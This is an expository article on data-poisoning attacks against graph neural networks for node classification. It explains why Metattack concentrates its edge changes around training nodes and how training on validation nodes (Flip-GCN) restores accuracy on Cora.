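# Adaptive attacks and defences for graph neural networks under data poisoning

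## How a graph is poisoned and what it means for an attack to adapt

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as papers that cite one another or bank accounts that exchange money. It computes its output for each item partly from the items linked to it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) lists fraud detection, recommendation and drug discovery among the uses of these models. Because such a model relies on links, an attacker can corrupt it by adding false ones to the data before training, which is called data poisoning.

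Research on poisoned graphs took off around 2018, and attacks and defences have developed in response to each other ever since. One group publishes an attack, and another builds a defence around a pattern in it. The value of that defence depends on how much damage an attacker who knows about it can still do while avoiding the pattern. If the attacker can do just as much damage, the defence protects nobody, but if avoiding the pattern halves the damage, the defence may be well worth having.

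### Labelling papers by their citations

Nearly all of this work concerns node classification, which means predicting the class of every node in one graph when only some nodes have known labels. The usual test graph is Cora, whose nodes are machine-learning papers and whose edges are citations between them. Its seven classes are topics such as reinforcement learning or genetic algorithms, and each paper has 1,433 features that record which words occur in it. The full graph has 2,708 papers in 78 disconnected pieces, according to *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (2019), but robustness researchers mostly keep only the largest piece. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhan and Pei, 2021) lists 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges for Cora's largest piece, and 2,110 nodes, 3,668 edges and six classes for that of Citeseer, a second citation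 graph.

The standard model for the task is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Write $A$ for the adjacency matrix, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if a citation joins papers $i$ and $j$ and 0 if none does, and $X$ for the table of features. A two-layer GCN computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

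It is easiest to read from the inside out. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each paper's features with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' (not quite an average, since the weights need not add up to one). The weight matrix $W^{(0)}$ turns the result into a shorter list of numbers, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The second layer averages over neighbours once more, $W^{(1)}$ produces one score per class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The identity matrix $I$ gives each paper a link to itself, so that its own words stay in the mixture, while $\tilde{D}$ holds each paper's number of links, self-link included, and scales the weights down for papers with many of them. Two rounds of averaging mean that a prediction depends on everything within two steps of the paper. Training adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ to minimise

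$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = -\sum_{v \in \text{training nodes}} \ln Z_{v,\,c_v},$$

where $c_v$ is the true class of node $v$. The loss is large when the model gives a true class a low probability.

Averaging helps because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called homophily. By the measure in *GraphGLOW* (2023), homophily is 0.77 for Cora and 0.63 for Citeseer, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 for four social networks. The benefit of averaging is large. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN classified 79.8% of nodes correctly, compared with 55.9% for a two-layer network that ignores the edges.

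The same averaging explains why a false edge does harm. A paper in Cora has about four links on average. If an attacker links such a paper, whose neighbours are as well connected as itself, to a similar paper from another class, $\hat{A}$ gives the new neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each of the four genuine neighbours about 0.18, so roughly 16% of the mixture now comes from the wrong class. For a paper with a single genuine link, the share is more than a quarter. The edge affects both papers, and the second layer passes the words from the other class on to their neighbours. The harm spreads further if one of the two is a training node, because the GCN then fits its weights to a mixture of words that does not match the label and applies those weights to every node in the graph.

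Attackers do favour such edges. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, found that attacks tend to link different communities and to link papers with dissimilar features. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) introduced a poisoning attack called Metattack in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. Of the changes it made to the Cora-ML graph, 71.4% were new edges between classes and 15.3% were deletions of edges within a class. The argument would be much weaker for a graph with little homophily, where edges between classes are normal.

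### The split, and what it does not hide

Researchers in this field usually use 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. On Cora, that makes about 250 training papers, 250 validation papers and just under 2,000 test papers. Researchers use the training labels to fit the weights and the validation labels to choose settings, such as the size of the hidden layer or when to stop training. Kipf and Welling state that they did not train on the validation labels. A defender therefore has about 250 true labels that ordinary training does not use to fit the weights.

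Papers score the model on the test nodes, some by accuracy and others by misclassification rate, which is 100% minus the accuracy. For example, Zügner and Günnemann report a misclassification rate of 16.6% for a GCN on the clean Cora-ML graph, which is an accuracy of 83.4%.

The test nodes take part in training even though their labels are kept secret. They sit in the same graph as the training nodes, and the GCN averages their features into those of any training node within two steps. In this setting, called transductive learning, the defender has every node, feature and edge from the start and lacks only some labels. In inductive learning, the nodes to classify arrive after training. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, found that most published attacks on single nodes or on node classification assume the transductive setting. The attacker in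 these studies normally has the same view of the graph as the defender, including the test nodes. The defender has no untouched data outside the graph to fall back on.

Much of the evidence about attack and defence comes from Cora and Citeseer, which are small, or from graphs like them. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), whose *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* is the main study of adaptive attacks in this field, called larger datasets "barely possible" because most defences do not scale, although they did attack one defence on a graph of 170,000 nodes. Newer work covers a wider range of graphs but still uses the old ones. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (2025) uses the trimmed Cora and Citeseer alongside networks of Amazon products and a citation graph with 1.2 million edges. *Are LLMs Better GNN Helpers?* (2025) tests only on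 citation graphs. Graphs with similar or identical names can also differ. Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, is a different graph from Cora, and the Citeseer that Zügner and Günnemann used has 3,757 edges, while Zhan and Pei's has 3,668.

### The attacker moves first

A poisoning attack changes the graph before the defender trains on it. The attacker faces no finished model, then, because the choice of edges helps to determine what the model will be. Mujkanovic and colleagues write this as a problem on two levels:

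$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A', X),\, y\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y$ stands for the labels. In the right-hand part, the defender treats the altered graph $A'$ as clean and finds the weights $\theta^*$ that best fit the training labels. The left-hand part is the attacker's search through the permitted graphs $\Phi(A)$ for the one whose trained model performs worst. Performance is measured over all test nodes in an untargeted attack, and on one or a few chosen nodes in a targeted attack.

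The attacker doesn't know the test labels, so it must substitute something else, such as the labels a model predicts. The search space is also very large. Cora has about 3.1 million pairs of nodes, each of which the attacker could connect or disconnect, and testing each candidate graph would require a new training run. Metattack avoids this exhaustive search by using a gradient taken through the training run to choose one edge at a time.

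The attacker has a budget of $\Delta$ edges to add or remove, with additions and deletions counted equally. The perturbation rate expresses this budget as a share of the edges in the original graph, $\delta = \Delta/|E|$. At a rate of 5%, the attacker may change 253 edges in Cora and 183 in Citeseer. The attacker chooses where to make these changes, which matters a lot on a graph as small as Cora, where 253 edges are enough to give every training paper one false link. Zügner and Günnemann also forbid the attacker to cut a node off entirely or to shift the distribution of link counts noticeably. Mujkanovic and colleagues impose only the budget, so attackers in two papers need not be equally free at the same rate.

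If the clean graph $A$ replaces $A'$ in the defender's half of the formula, the formula describes an evasion attack, in which the defender trains on clean data and the attacker changes the graph afterwards. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) define poisoning and evasion this way, with a single formula, in their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*. Evasion is easier for the attacker because the model is already fixed. However, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that evasion is mostly unrealistic here, because in the transductive case the defender trains on the same graph that needs labels, including the attacker's changes. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) makes the related point that a graph which changes after training strictly belongs to inductive learning.

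Poisoning and evasion also do their damage in different places. Zügner and Günnemann trained one GCN on the clean Cora-ML graph and another after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges, then tested each on the other's graph. The accuracy of the cleanly trained weights fell only from 85% to 83% on the poisoned graph, while the weights from poisoned training reached only about 50% on the clean graph, so the damage was in the weights. This doesn't show that a GCN resists evasion, because Metattack chose those edges to spoil training, and an attacker trying to fool a trained model would choose others.

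### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge limits how well they can solve the outer problem. In a white-box attack, they know the graph, the features, the labels, the model and its weights. Hardly any real attacker knows this much, but it is the right assumption for working out the worst case.

In a grey-box attack such as Metattack, the attacker has the data but not the model. Metattack's attacker sees the graph, the features and the training labels, and trains a surrogate model to stand in for the defender's unknown one. Access to the training labels also tells the attacker which nodes the defender trains on.

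An attacker with even less knowledge has only the graph and the features. Zhan and Pei call this setting black-box and rule out queries to the model as impractical. Their attacker has no labels to train a surrogate on and cannot tell training nodes from test nodes. Others use the term differently. Jin, Li and colleagues let a black-box attacker query the model and see its outputs, and *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024) also includes the model's output in what such an attacker can obtain.

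### Transfer attacks and adaptive attacks

A transfer attack is computed against one model, usually an undefended GCN, and then applied to a different one. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that researchers proposing defences had relied almost entirely on transfer attacks, often without saying so. They ran Metattack or something similar against a plain GCN, applied their own model to the poisoned graph, and reported how accurate it remained.

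A model's robustness at a given budget is its accuracy on the worst graph within that budget. Any particular attack produces one such graph, and the model's accuracy on it is at least as high as on the worst one. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack gives a loose one. A transfer attack that breaks a defence shows that the defence is not robust at that budget, but if the defence survives, either it is strong or the attack missed the changes that would break it.

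The second possibility is plausible because so many defences are built around a quirk of a known attack. For example, a defence might delete every edge between papers that share few words. Attacks on an undefended GCN add many such edges because they have no reason to avoid them, so the filter removes much of the poison and accuracy recovers. An attacker who knows about the filter adds edges only between papers that share enough words. Each of these edges may do less harm, but the filter removes none of them. Across the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked, measured robustness fell by about 40% on average when the attacks were adaptive.

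Transfer attacks still have some value. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data, so resistance to uninformed attackers is worth something. A failed adaptive attack also doesn't prove that a defence is robust, because a stronger attack may exist.

An attacker can adapt without full knowledge. Mujkanovic and colleagues give their attacker the weights, the data and every detail of the defence because they want the tightest bound they can get. But an attacker who has only heard that defenders now train on nodes outside the labelled training set can adapt by placing edges elsewhere, without knowing the weights or which nodes the defender will pick. Results from partly informed attackers are harder to interpret, because when such an attack does little damage, the defence may be good or the attacker may have known too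 little.

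## Metattack and why its edges gather around the training nodes

Before Metattack, published attacks on node classification aimed at one chosen node at a time. Zügner and Günnemann designed Metattack to lower accuracy over the whole graph, and researchers still use it to test new defences on small graphs. *RGDM* (2026), for instance, uses the Meta-Self version on Cora and Citeseer because it is the most destructive.

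### One edge at a time

In Meta-Self, the attacker first builds the surrogate model. Zügner and Günnemann use a two-layer GCN without the ReLU step, which leaves

$$f_\theta(A, X) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}^2 X W\big).$$

Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ twice still gives each node information from everything within two steps, but a single weight matrix replaces the original two. The attacker trains this model on the clean graph with the known training labels and records its predictions for every other node. The attacker then treats these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as true labels.

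The attacker then goes through a loop that changes one edge per pass:

1. Give the surrogate fresh random weights and train it on the current graph for 100 steps, using only the training labels.
2. Compute the attack loss, which is the trained surrogate's error on the unlabelled nodes, measured against their pseudo-labels.
3. Differentiate that loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix $A$.
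4. Turn the gradients into a score for each pair of nodes, and add or remove the edge with the best score that the constraints allow.

The loop ends when the budget is spent. A 10% attack on Cora takes 506 passes, or about 50,000 training steps.

The third step is the unusual one, because the graph affects the attack loss by two routes. Gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ updates the weights by $\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_s, A)$, so the weights after $T$ steps depend on $A$ as well. The full gradient is

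$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_{s+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_s}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_s, A).$$

The first term measures how an edge affects the predictions with the weights held fixed, and the second measures how it affects the weights. The random starting weights do not depend on the graph, so $d\theta_0/dA$ is zero, and each training step adds a contribution. The sum is the meta-gradient. Researchers in meta-learning use such gradients to tune settings like the learning rate. Zügner and Günnemann treat the graph itself as the setting and tune it to make the trained model perform worse.

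A citation is either there or not, so nobody can change it by a tiny amount. The attacker ignores this while differentiating, lets the entries of $A$ take fractional values, and then makes a whole change. The score of a pair $(u,v)$ is

$$S(u,v) = \nabla^{\text{meta}}_{A_{uv}} \cdot (1 - 2A_{uv}).$$

For an unlinked pair, the score is the gradient itself. For a linked pair, the sign flips, because removing an edge lowers the pair's entry in the adjacency matrix. The method can go wrong because the gradient describes the effect of a small change while the attacker makes a large one, and because the attacker does not search for combinations of edges that work well together.

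Zügner and Günnemann also tried a variant called Meta-Train, which replaces the loss in step 2 with the loss on the training nodes. They reasoned that a model with a high training error will probably do badly on other nodes too. With 5% of the edges changed on Cora-ML, Meta-Train raised the GCN's misclassification rate from 16.6% to 22.0%, and Meta-Self raised it to 24.5%. With 10% changed, Meta-Train did more damage, raising the rate to 37.3%, compared with 34.5% for Meta-Self. On Citeseer, Meta-Self did more damage at both 5% and 10%.

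The attack takes a lot of computation and memory because the attacker needs a gradient for every pair of nodes and must store the weights from every training step. Zügner and Günnemann also offer approximations that add up simple gradients along the training run instead of differentiating through it. These avoid storing the weights but still need a gradient for every pair. Zügner and Günnemann estimate that an ordinary graphics card can handle graphs of about 20,000 nodes.

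### Where the edges fall

The attack loop has no rule favouring any part of the graph, yet the edges it changes are concentrated in a small part of it, around the training nodes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, counted these edges on Cora, with 10% of the nodes used for training and a perturbation rate of 10%. Of the 505 edges that Metattack changed, 60 join two training nodes, 442 join a training node to another node, and 3 touch no training node. If the attacker had picked node pairs at random, about 409 would have touched no training node.

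Li and colleagues measure this preference with an intention score. They divide the graph into three regions, according to whether an edge has two, one or no ends among the training nodes, and compute for each region

$$\mathrm{IS}_i = \frac{|\tilde{E}_i| / |\tilde{E}|}{|E_i| / |E|},$$

where $\tilde{E}$ is the set of edges the attacker changed and $E$ the set of original edges. A score of 1 means that the region received its fair share. For edges between two training nodes, the numerator is 60/505, or 0.1188. The published score is 11.88, so the denominator must be 0.01.

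That denominator is the share of node *pairs* in the region (0.1 × 0.1), although the formula is written in terms of edges. The pair shares for the other two regions, 0.18 and 0.81, reproduce the other published scores, 4.86 and 0.007. Using pairs instead of edges makes little difference when the split is random, because the original edges should then fall into the regions in roughly the same proportions as the pairs. On Citeseer, counts in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) imply that about 0.8% of the original edges join two training nodes and about 17% join a training node to a node outside the training set.

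Cora has about 248 training nodes. Of the edges Metattack changes, 60 are between two training nodes and 442 are between a training node and another node. Training nodes therefore have 562 ends of changed edges, or about 2.3 each, while the remaining 2,237 nodes have 448, or 0.2 each. The mean degree on Cora is about 4. If four-fifths of the changes are additions, as on Cora-ML, the average training node gains 1.8 false neighbours and loses about half a genuine one, so roughly a third of its neighbours are false. At least four-fifths of the other nodes keep exactly the neighbours they had.

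Zhan and Pei noticed the pattern two years before Li and colleagues. In their runs on Cora, once the perturbation rate for the whole graph reached 20%, the attacker had changed more edges inside the training set than it originally contained. Later attacks built on the meta-gradient show the same pattern. Yoon and colleagues changed 5% of the edges on Citeseer with Metattack and three of its successors, EpoAtk, AtkSE and GraD. Each attack placed an average of no more than 0.5 edges between unlabelled nodes.

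### The pull of the training loss

The edges gather there because of the second term of the meta-gradient. The training loss sums errors over the training nodes only, and a two-layer GCN computes each node's prediction from the part of the graph within two steps of it. An edge with both ends more than two steps from every training node therefore cannot change the weights.

Edges in between have a weak effect. Suppose every node has four links and the attacker wants to bring a node $w$ from another class into the mixture of a training node. With a direct link, $w$ and its neighbours supply about 18% of what the surrogate computes for the training node after two rounds of averaging. If the attacker links $w$ to one of the training node's neighbours instead, only $w$ contributes, and its share is about 3%. An attacker who wants to spoil the weights with few edges will therefore attach those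 edges directly to training nodes.

Yoon and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring the two parts of the meta-gradient separately on Citeseer. The direct effect on predictions was about as large for pairs of unlabelled nodes as for pairs that included a training node, but the effect through training was much larger for the latter. When they removed the effect through training by training the surrogate once and freezing its weights, more of the edges joined unlabelled nodes and the attack did less damage.

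Li and colleagues made a fuller comparison on Cora at a 10% rate. A GCN reaches 83.56% accuracy on the clean graph. They varied which nodes the attack loss covers and how the attacker treats the surrogate's weights. "Through training" means that the attacker uses the full meta-gradient. "Detached" means that the attacker retrains the surrogate after each change but does not differentiate through the training. "Fixed" means that the attacker keeps the weights learned on the clean graph throughout.

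| Attack loss computed on | Gradient | Edges with two training nodes | With one | With none | GCN accuracy after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training nodes | Through training | 73 | 432 | 1 | 73.37% |
| Training nodes | Detached | 74 | 431 | 1 | 79.94% |
| Training nodes | Fixed | 76 | 422 | 8 | 79.63% |
| Unlabelled nodes | Through training | 60 | 442 | 3 | 71.62% |
| Unlabelled nodes | Detached | 0 | 73 | 433 | 81.73% |
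| Unlabelled nodes | Fixed | 0 | 77 | 429 | 82.80% |

Standard Metattack computes its attack loss on the unlabelled nodes, but its edges gather around the training nodes because it differentiates through training. Without this meta-gradient, the edges would go to the unlabelled nodes. If the attack loss is computed on the training nodes instead, the edges gather around them with or without the meta-gradient, since those nodes' predictions depend mostly on their own neighbourhoods.

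Location explains only part of the damage. The first two rows of the table have almost identical counts, but the full meta-gradient lowers accuracy by 10.2 points and the detached version by 3.6. Some edges that touch a training node are far more harmful than others, and the attacker needs the meta-gradient to find them. Errors in the pseudo-labels hardly matter. When Li and colleagues gave Metattack the true labels of the unlabelled nodes, the GCN's accuracy was 71.33%, compared with 71.62% for pseudo-labels.

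Yoon and colleagues regard the concentration as a flaw. They argue that most pairs of nodes contain no training node, so an attack that never considers those pairs must miss some harmful edges. They added a term to the surrogate's training loss that also covers unlabelled nodes. With 5% of the edges changed, their attack reduced the accuracy of a GCN to 75.3% on Cora and 63.9% on Citeseer, compared with 76.9% and 65.9% under Metattack. Including the missed edges therefore seems to help, but a gain of two points or less against an undefended GCN is small compared with what the meta-gradient contributes.

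### An attack without the meta-gradient

The usual alternative is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Xu, Chen and colleagues adapted to graphs in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019). Their attacker gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no decision. In each round, the attacker moves all these numbers a little in the direction that worsens the model's predictions. If their sum then exceeds the budget, the attacker subtracts the same constant from all of them and cuts the results off at 0 and 1, choosing the constant so that the total fits. After 200 rounds, the attacker treats the numbers as probabilities, draws 20 random sets of edges from them, and keeps the most harmful set within the budget.

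Xu and colleagues designed PGD for a model that is already trained, so the weights stay fixed during the attack. With 5% of the edges changed on Cora, PGD raised the misclassification rate of a fixed GCN from 18.2% to 28.0%, while Meta-Self raised it to 22.7%. Their second attack, built for models that retrain, alternates between updating the weights and updating the edges. It came close to Meta-Self on both Cora and Citeseer, although they caution that the retrained weights in that comparison may have been poor.

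PGD becomes a poisoning attack when the defender trains a new model on the graph it produces. The damage then depends on which nodes are in PGD's loss. Li and colleagues tested this on Cora, with PGD changing 10% of the edges. When the loss was on the training nodes, 99.8% of the changed edges touched at least one training node, and accuracy fell from 83.56% to 77.92%. When the loss was on the unlabelled nodes, 74% of the changed edges touched no training node, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 83.55%.

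When Li and colleagues applied the second set of edges to a GCN already trained on the clean graph, accuracy dropped to 81.94%, compared with 83.39% for the first set. A model trained on the altered graph can presumably adjust its weights and recover the difference. Li and colleagues give two further reasons why the loss on unlabelled nodes achieves so little. There are many of these nodes, so a fixed number of edges changes each one less, and the error measure in the study directs edges to nodes that the model already gets wrong.

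The choice of loss probably also explains why two papers seem to disagree about PGD. Li and colleagues report that PGD always attacks training nodes, whereas Yoon and colleagues found that 68% of its edges on Citeseer joined two unlabelled nodes. Li and colleagues use the training loss for PGD in their main comparisons. Xu and colleagues' original formula sums the loss over every node in the graph, and if Yoon and colleagues kept to it, about 90% of the nodes in their loss were unlabelled.

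PGD is faster than Metattack. In tests by Li and colleagues, a 5% attack on Citeseer took about 7 seconds with PGD and 129 seconds with Metattack. Both ran out of memory on a citation graph of 169,343 nodes.

### Growing the training set

If Metattack attached edges to training nodes simply because those nodes have labels, it would keep doing so however many nodes were labelled. Li and colleagues increased the share of Cora's nodes used for training from 10% to 90% and repeated both Metattack and PGD at a 10% rate, using the training loss for PGD. The table gives the intention scores for pairs without a training node.

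| Training share | Clean accuracy | Metattack score | Accuracy under Metattack | PGD score | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.56% | 0.007 | 71.62% | 0.002 | 77.92% |
| 30% | 86.99% | 0.290 | 81.27% | 0.008 | 84.56% |
| 50% | 87.22% | 0.901 | 83.05% | 0.008 | 86.91% |
| 70% | 89.98% | 1.625 | 81.92% | 0.000 | 89.55% |
| 90% | 93.69% | 8.893 | 79.38% | 0.000 | 93.54% |

When half of the nodes are in the training set, Metattack spreads its changed edges almost evenly over the graph. At 90%, the changed edges concentrate around the few non-training nodes. The score of 8.893 sounds more extreme than it is, because pairs without a training node make up only 1% of all pairs and receive about 9% of the changed edges. Another 62% connect a training node to a non-training node. Each non-training node has about 1.6 ends of changed edges and each training node about 0.3, roughly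 the reverse of the pattern at 10%.

The damage follows the same curve. Metattack lowers the GCN's accuracy by 11.9 points when 10% of the nodes are in the training set, 4.2 points at 50% and 14.3 points at 90%. PGD lowers it by 5.6 points at 10% and has almost no effect from 50% onwards. The pattern was similar on Citeseer and on a network of political blogs, and it held when Li and colleagues tried two other formulas for the attack loss.

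Both terms of the meta-gradient help to explain this shift. When the training set is large, one edge affects only a small part of the training loss and barely changes the weights. The attack loss also covers fewer nodes as the training set grows, so an edge attached to one of those nodes has a larger direct effect on the attack loss. Metattack scores every edge by the sum of the two effects, so the highest-scoring edges shift towards the non-training nodes.

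An attacker could get some of this flexibility by choosing the loss by hand. When Li and colleagues put 80% of the nodes in training, the detached version with the loss on unlabelled nodes lowered accuracy to 81.44%, close to the 80.32% under Metattack. Choosing the right loss is therefore nearly enough with a large training set, but not with a small one, where the best attack without the meta-gradient in the table of variants left the GCN at 79.63% accuracy, eight points higher than under Metattack.

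### Why the smaller side is the easier target

Li and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why a small training set attracts the edges. They average each node's features with those of its neighbours and call the result its community feature, $\tilde{x}$. On a clean graph, they assume, the community features of training nodes and test nodes in the same class follow the same distribution. An attack drives the two apart, and a model that has learned from one distribution then has to classify nodes from the other. They define the distribution shift as

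$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{train}}(\tilde{x} \mid c)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{test}}(\tilde{x} \mid c)\big),$$

where $C$ is the set of classes and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. According to the theorem, adding a fixed number of wrong-class edges evenly among the training nodes causes a larger shift when the training set is smaller.

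The proof uses a simplified graph with two classes, 0 and 1. Every node has exactly $k$ neighbours, and a share $h \ge 1/2$ of them belongs to its own class. Each node's $d$ features are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ or $\mu_1$, depending on its class, and a diagonal covariance matrix $\Lambda$ shared by both classes. The attacker only adds edges, each joining two training nodes of different classes.

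Let the graph have $N$ nodes, and let the training share be $t$ and the perturbation rate $\Delta$. There are $Nk/2$ edges to begin with, so the attacker adds $\Delta Nk/2$, and these have $\Delta Nk$ ends. The $tN$ training nodes share the ends equally, which gives each of them

$$a = \frac{\Delta N k}{tN} = \frac{\Delta k}{t}$$

new neighbours from the wrong class. The training share is in the denominator, so halving the training set doubles the number of false neighbours per node.

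Now take a node of class 0. On the clean graph its community feature averages $k+1$ nodes, itself included, of which $1+hk$ belong to class 0. The mean of that average is

$$m_{\text{test}} = \frac{(1+hk)\,\mu_0 + (1-h)k\,\mu_1}{k+1},$$

and its covariance is $\Lambda/(k+1)$. This continues to hold for test nodes, which the attacker has not touched. For a training node, $a$ more nodes of class 1 enter the average, so the covariance becomes $\Lambda/(k+1+a)$ and the mean moves by

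$$m_{\text{train}} - m_{\text{test}} = \frac{a}{k+1+a}\cdot\frac{1+hk}{k+1}\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

With $S = 1 + a/(k+1)$ and $\delta$ for this difference in means, the divergence between the two normal distributions is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[d\big(\ln S + \tfrac{1}{S} - 1\big) + (k+1)\,\delta^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\delta\Big].$$

The first part increases with $S$ as long as $S$ is above 1, and the second increases with $a$ because $a/(k+1+a)$ does. Both therefore increase when $a$ increases, and $a$ increases when $t$ shrinks. The argument for class 1 is the same.

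Suppose, roughly as in Cora, that each node has four neighbours, three of them from its own class, and that the attacker adds 10% more edges. On the clean graph, 80% of a node's community feature comes from its own class. If a tenth of the nodes are in training, each of them gains four false neighbours and the share falls to 44%, so a training node looks more like the other class than its own. The share would be 69% with half of the nodes in training and 73% with nine-tenths. On Cora, Metattack adds fewer false neighbours per training node than the theorem's four, because most of its edges have only one end in the training set. With 2.3 false neighbours, the share would be about 55%.

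The same arithmetic may explain why Metattack mostly adds edges rather than removing them. Adding one wrong-class neighbour moves the mean by 13% of the distance between the two classes, while removing one neighbour from the node's own class moves it by only 5%.

The theorem is about distributions, not directly about accuracy, but experiments with very small training sets are consistent with it. Many papers outside this field train on 20 nodes per class, which on Cora means 140 nodes. Li and colleagues found that with this split and 5% of the edges changed, Metattack lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 17.4 points, compared with 7.2 when 10% of the nodes were in training. On Citeseer the losses were 17.7 and 3.5 points. Some of the difference may be due to the fragility of any model trained on so few labels.

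PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 nodes and three classes, is a more extreme case because 20 training nodes per class make only 60 in total. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) reports that poisoning had a devastating effect on PubMed and attributes this to the low share of labelled nodes. A 5% budget is about 2,200 edges, enough to give each training node about 37 false neighbours.

### Edges that act in one direction

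A false edge between a training node and a test node can distort the weights the model learns from the training node, or it can distort the test node's prediction. To find out which matters more, Li and colleagues took the edges of this kind that Metattack added to Cora and Citeseer and let each one pass features in only one direction.

Accuracy fell further than under ordinary Metattack when only the training nodes received features through the false edges. It fell much less when only the test nodes did. This agrees with Zügner and Günnemann's earlier finding that clean weights work almost as well on a poisoned graph as on a clean one. It also means that, in ordinary Metattack, passing features to the test nodes works slightly against the attacker. Li and colleagues suggest that this shifts the test nodes in the same direction as the training nodes, which brings the two distributions closer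 together again. These experiments treat citation links as mutual, so a real attacker could not make a false edge carry features in only one direction.

Concentrating the edges has side effects that a defender can use. Li and colleagues plotted the number of links per node after a 5% attack and found visibly more links on training nodes than on test nodes, which could reveal the attack. Zügner and Günnemann's limit on changes to link counts would not rule this out, because it applies to the distribution over the whole graph and does not compare training nodes with the others. The validation nodes have true labels and on average only about 0.2 changed edges each, so a defender can train on them instead.

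## Training on the validation nodes instead

Zhan and Pei built a defence called Flip-GCN on this idea. The defender swaps the training and validation nodes and then trains an ordinary GCN. The model, loss and poisoned graph stay the same, and the defender doesn't look for false edges.

### Results on Cora

Zhan and Pei tested the swap on Cora with the usual random split. They poisoned the graph with Metattack and removed its limit on changes to the degree distribution, so the attacker could add many edges to the training nodes. The table gives accuracy on the test nodes, with standard deviations.

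| Nodes used for training | 10% of edges changed | 20% of edges changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original training nodes (ordinary GCN) | 71.59% ± 1.79 | 55.88% ± 5.03 |
| Validation nodes (Flip-GCN) | 81.19% ± 0.89 | 80.50% ± 0.69 |

At the 10% rate, the ordinary GCN's accuracy almost matches the figure Li and colleagues report, so their clean-graph accuracy of 83.56% can serve as a baseline. Against that baseline, the swap recovers about 80% of the lost accuracy at the lower rate and 89% at the higher one. Doubling the attacker's budget lowers the ordinary GCN's accuracy by another 16 points but lowers Flip-GCN's by only 0.7, which is within one standard deviation.

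This is a large effect for such a simple change, but the table covers one graph, one attack and two rates. Zhan and Pei (2022) also examined PGD in the journal version, *Dealing with the unevenness*, and again concluded that training on the validation set severely weakens attacks of this kind. They used Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML, all citation graphs with fewer than 3,000 nodes.

### Why the swap works

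After the swap, the GCN fits its weights to nodes with true labels and few changed edges. Most of the false edges are at least one step away from the nodes in the training loss, so they affect the weights much less. The GCN therefore learns nearly the same weights as it would from a clean graph, and those weights lose little accuracy on a poisoned graph.

The defender also doesn't need predictions for the heavily poisoned nodes, which are the original training papers, because it already has their labels. Flip-GCN may well misclassify many of these papers, since their neighbourhoods are still full of false links.

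The swap does not lower expected accuracy on a clean graph if the two sets are random and equal in size. A defender who was sure the graph was clean might do better by training on both sets together, so the comparison makes the swap look slightly better than it is.

### Lightly attacked is not the same as verified

Nobody has checked that the validation nodes are clean. Their labels are correct because this kind of attacker cannot change labels, and their links are mostly genuine because Metattack gains little by changing them. At a 10% perturbation rate, about 50 endpoints of changed edges still fall on Cora's 248 validation nodes. Roughly a third of those nodes also neighbour a training node, so some false words reach them in the second round of averaging.

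A defender could try to verify the links. On Cora, that would mean checking about 1,000 citations against the papers' bibliographies, which is tedious but possible. Checking would help less in a payment network, where an attacker can create a misleading link by making a real payment.

### Labels, and a way to choose the model

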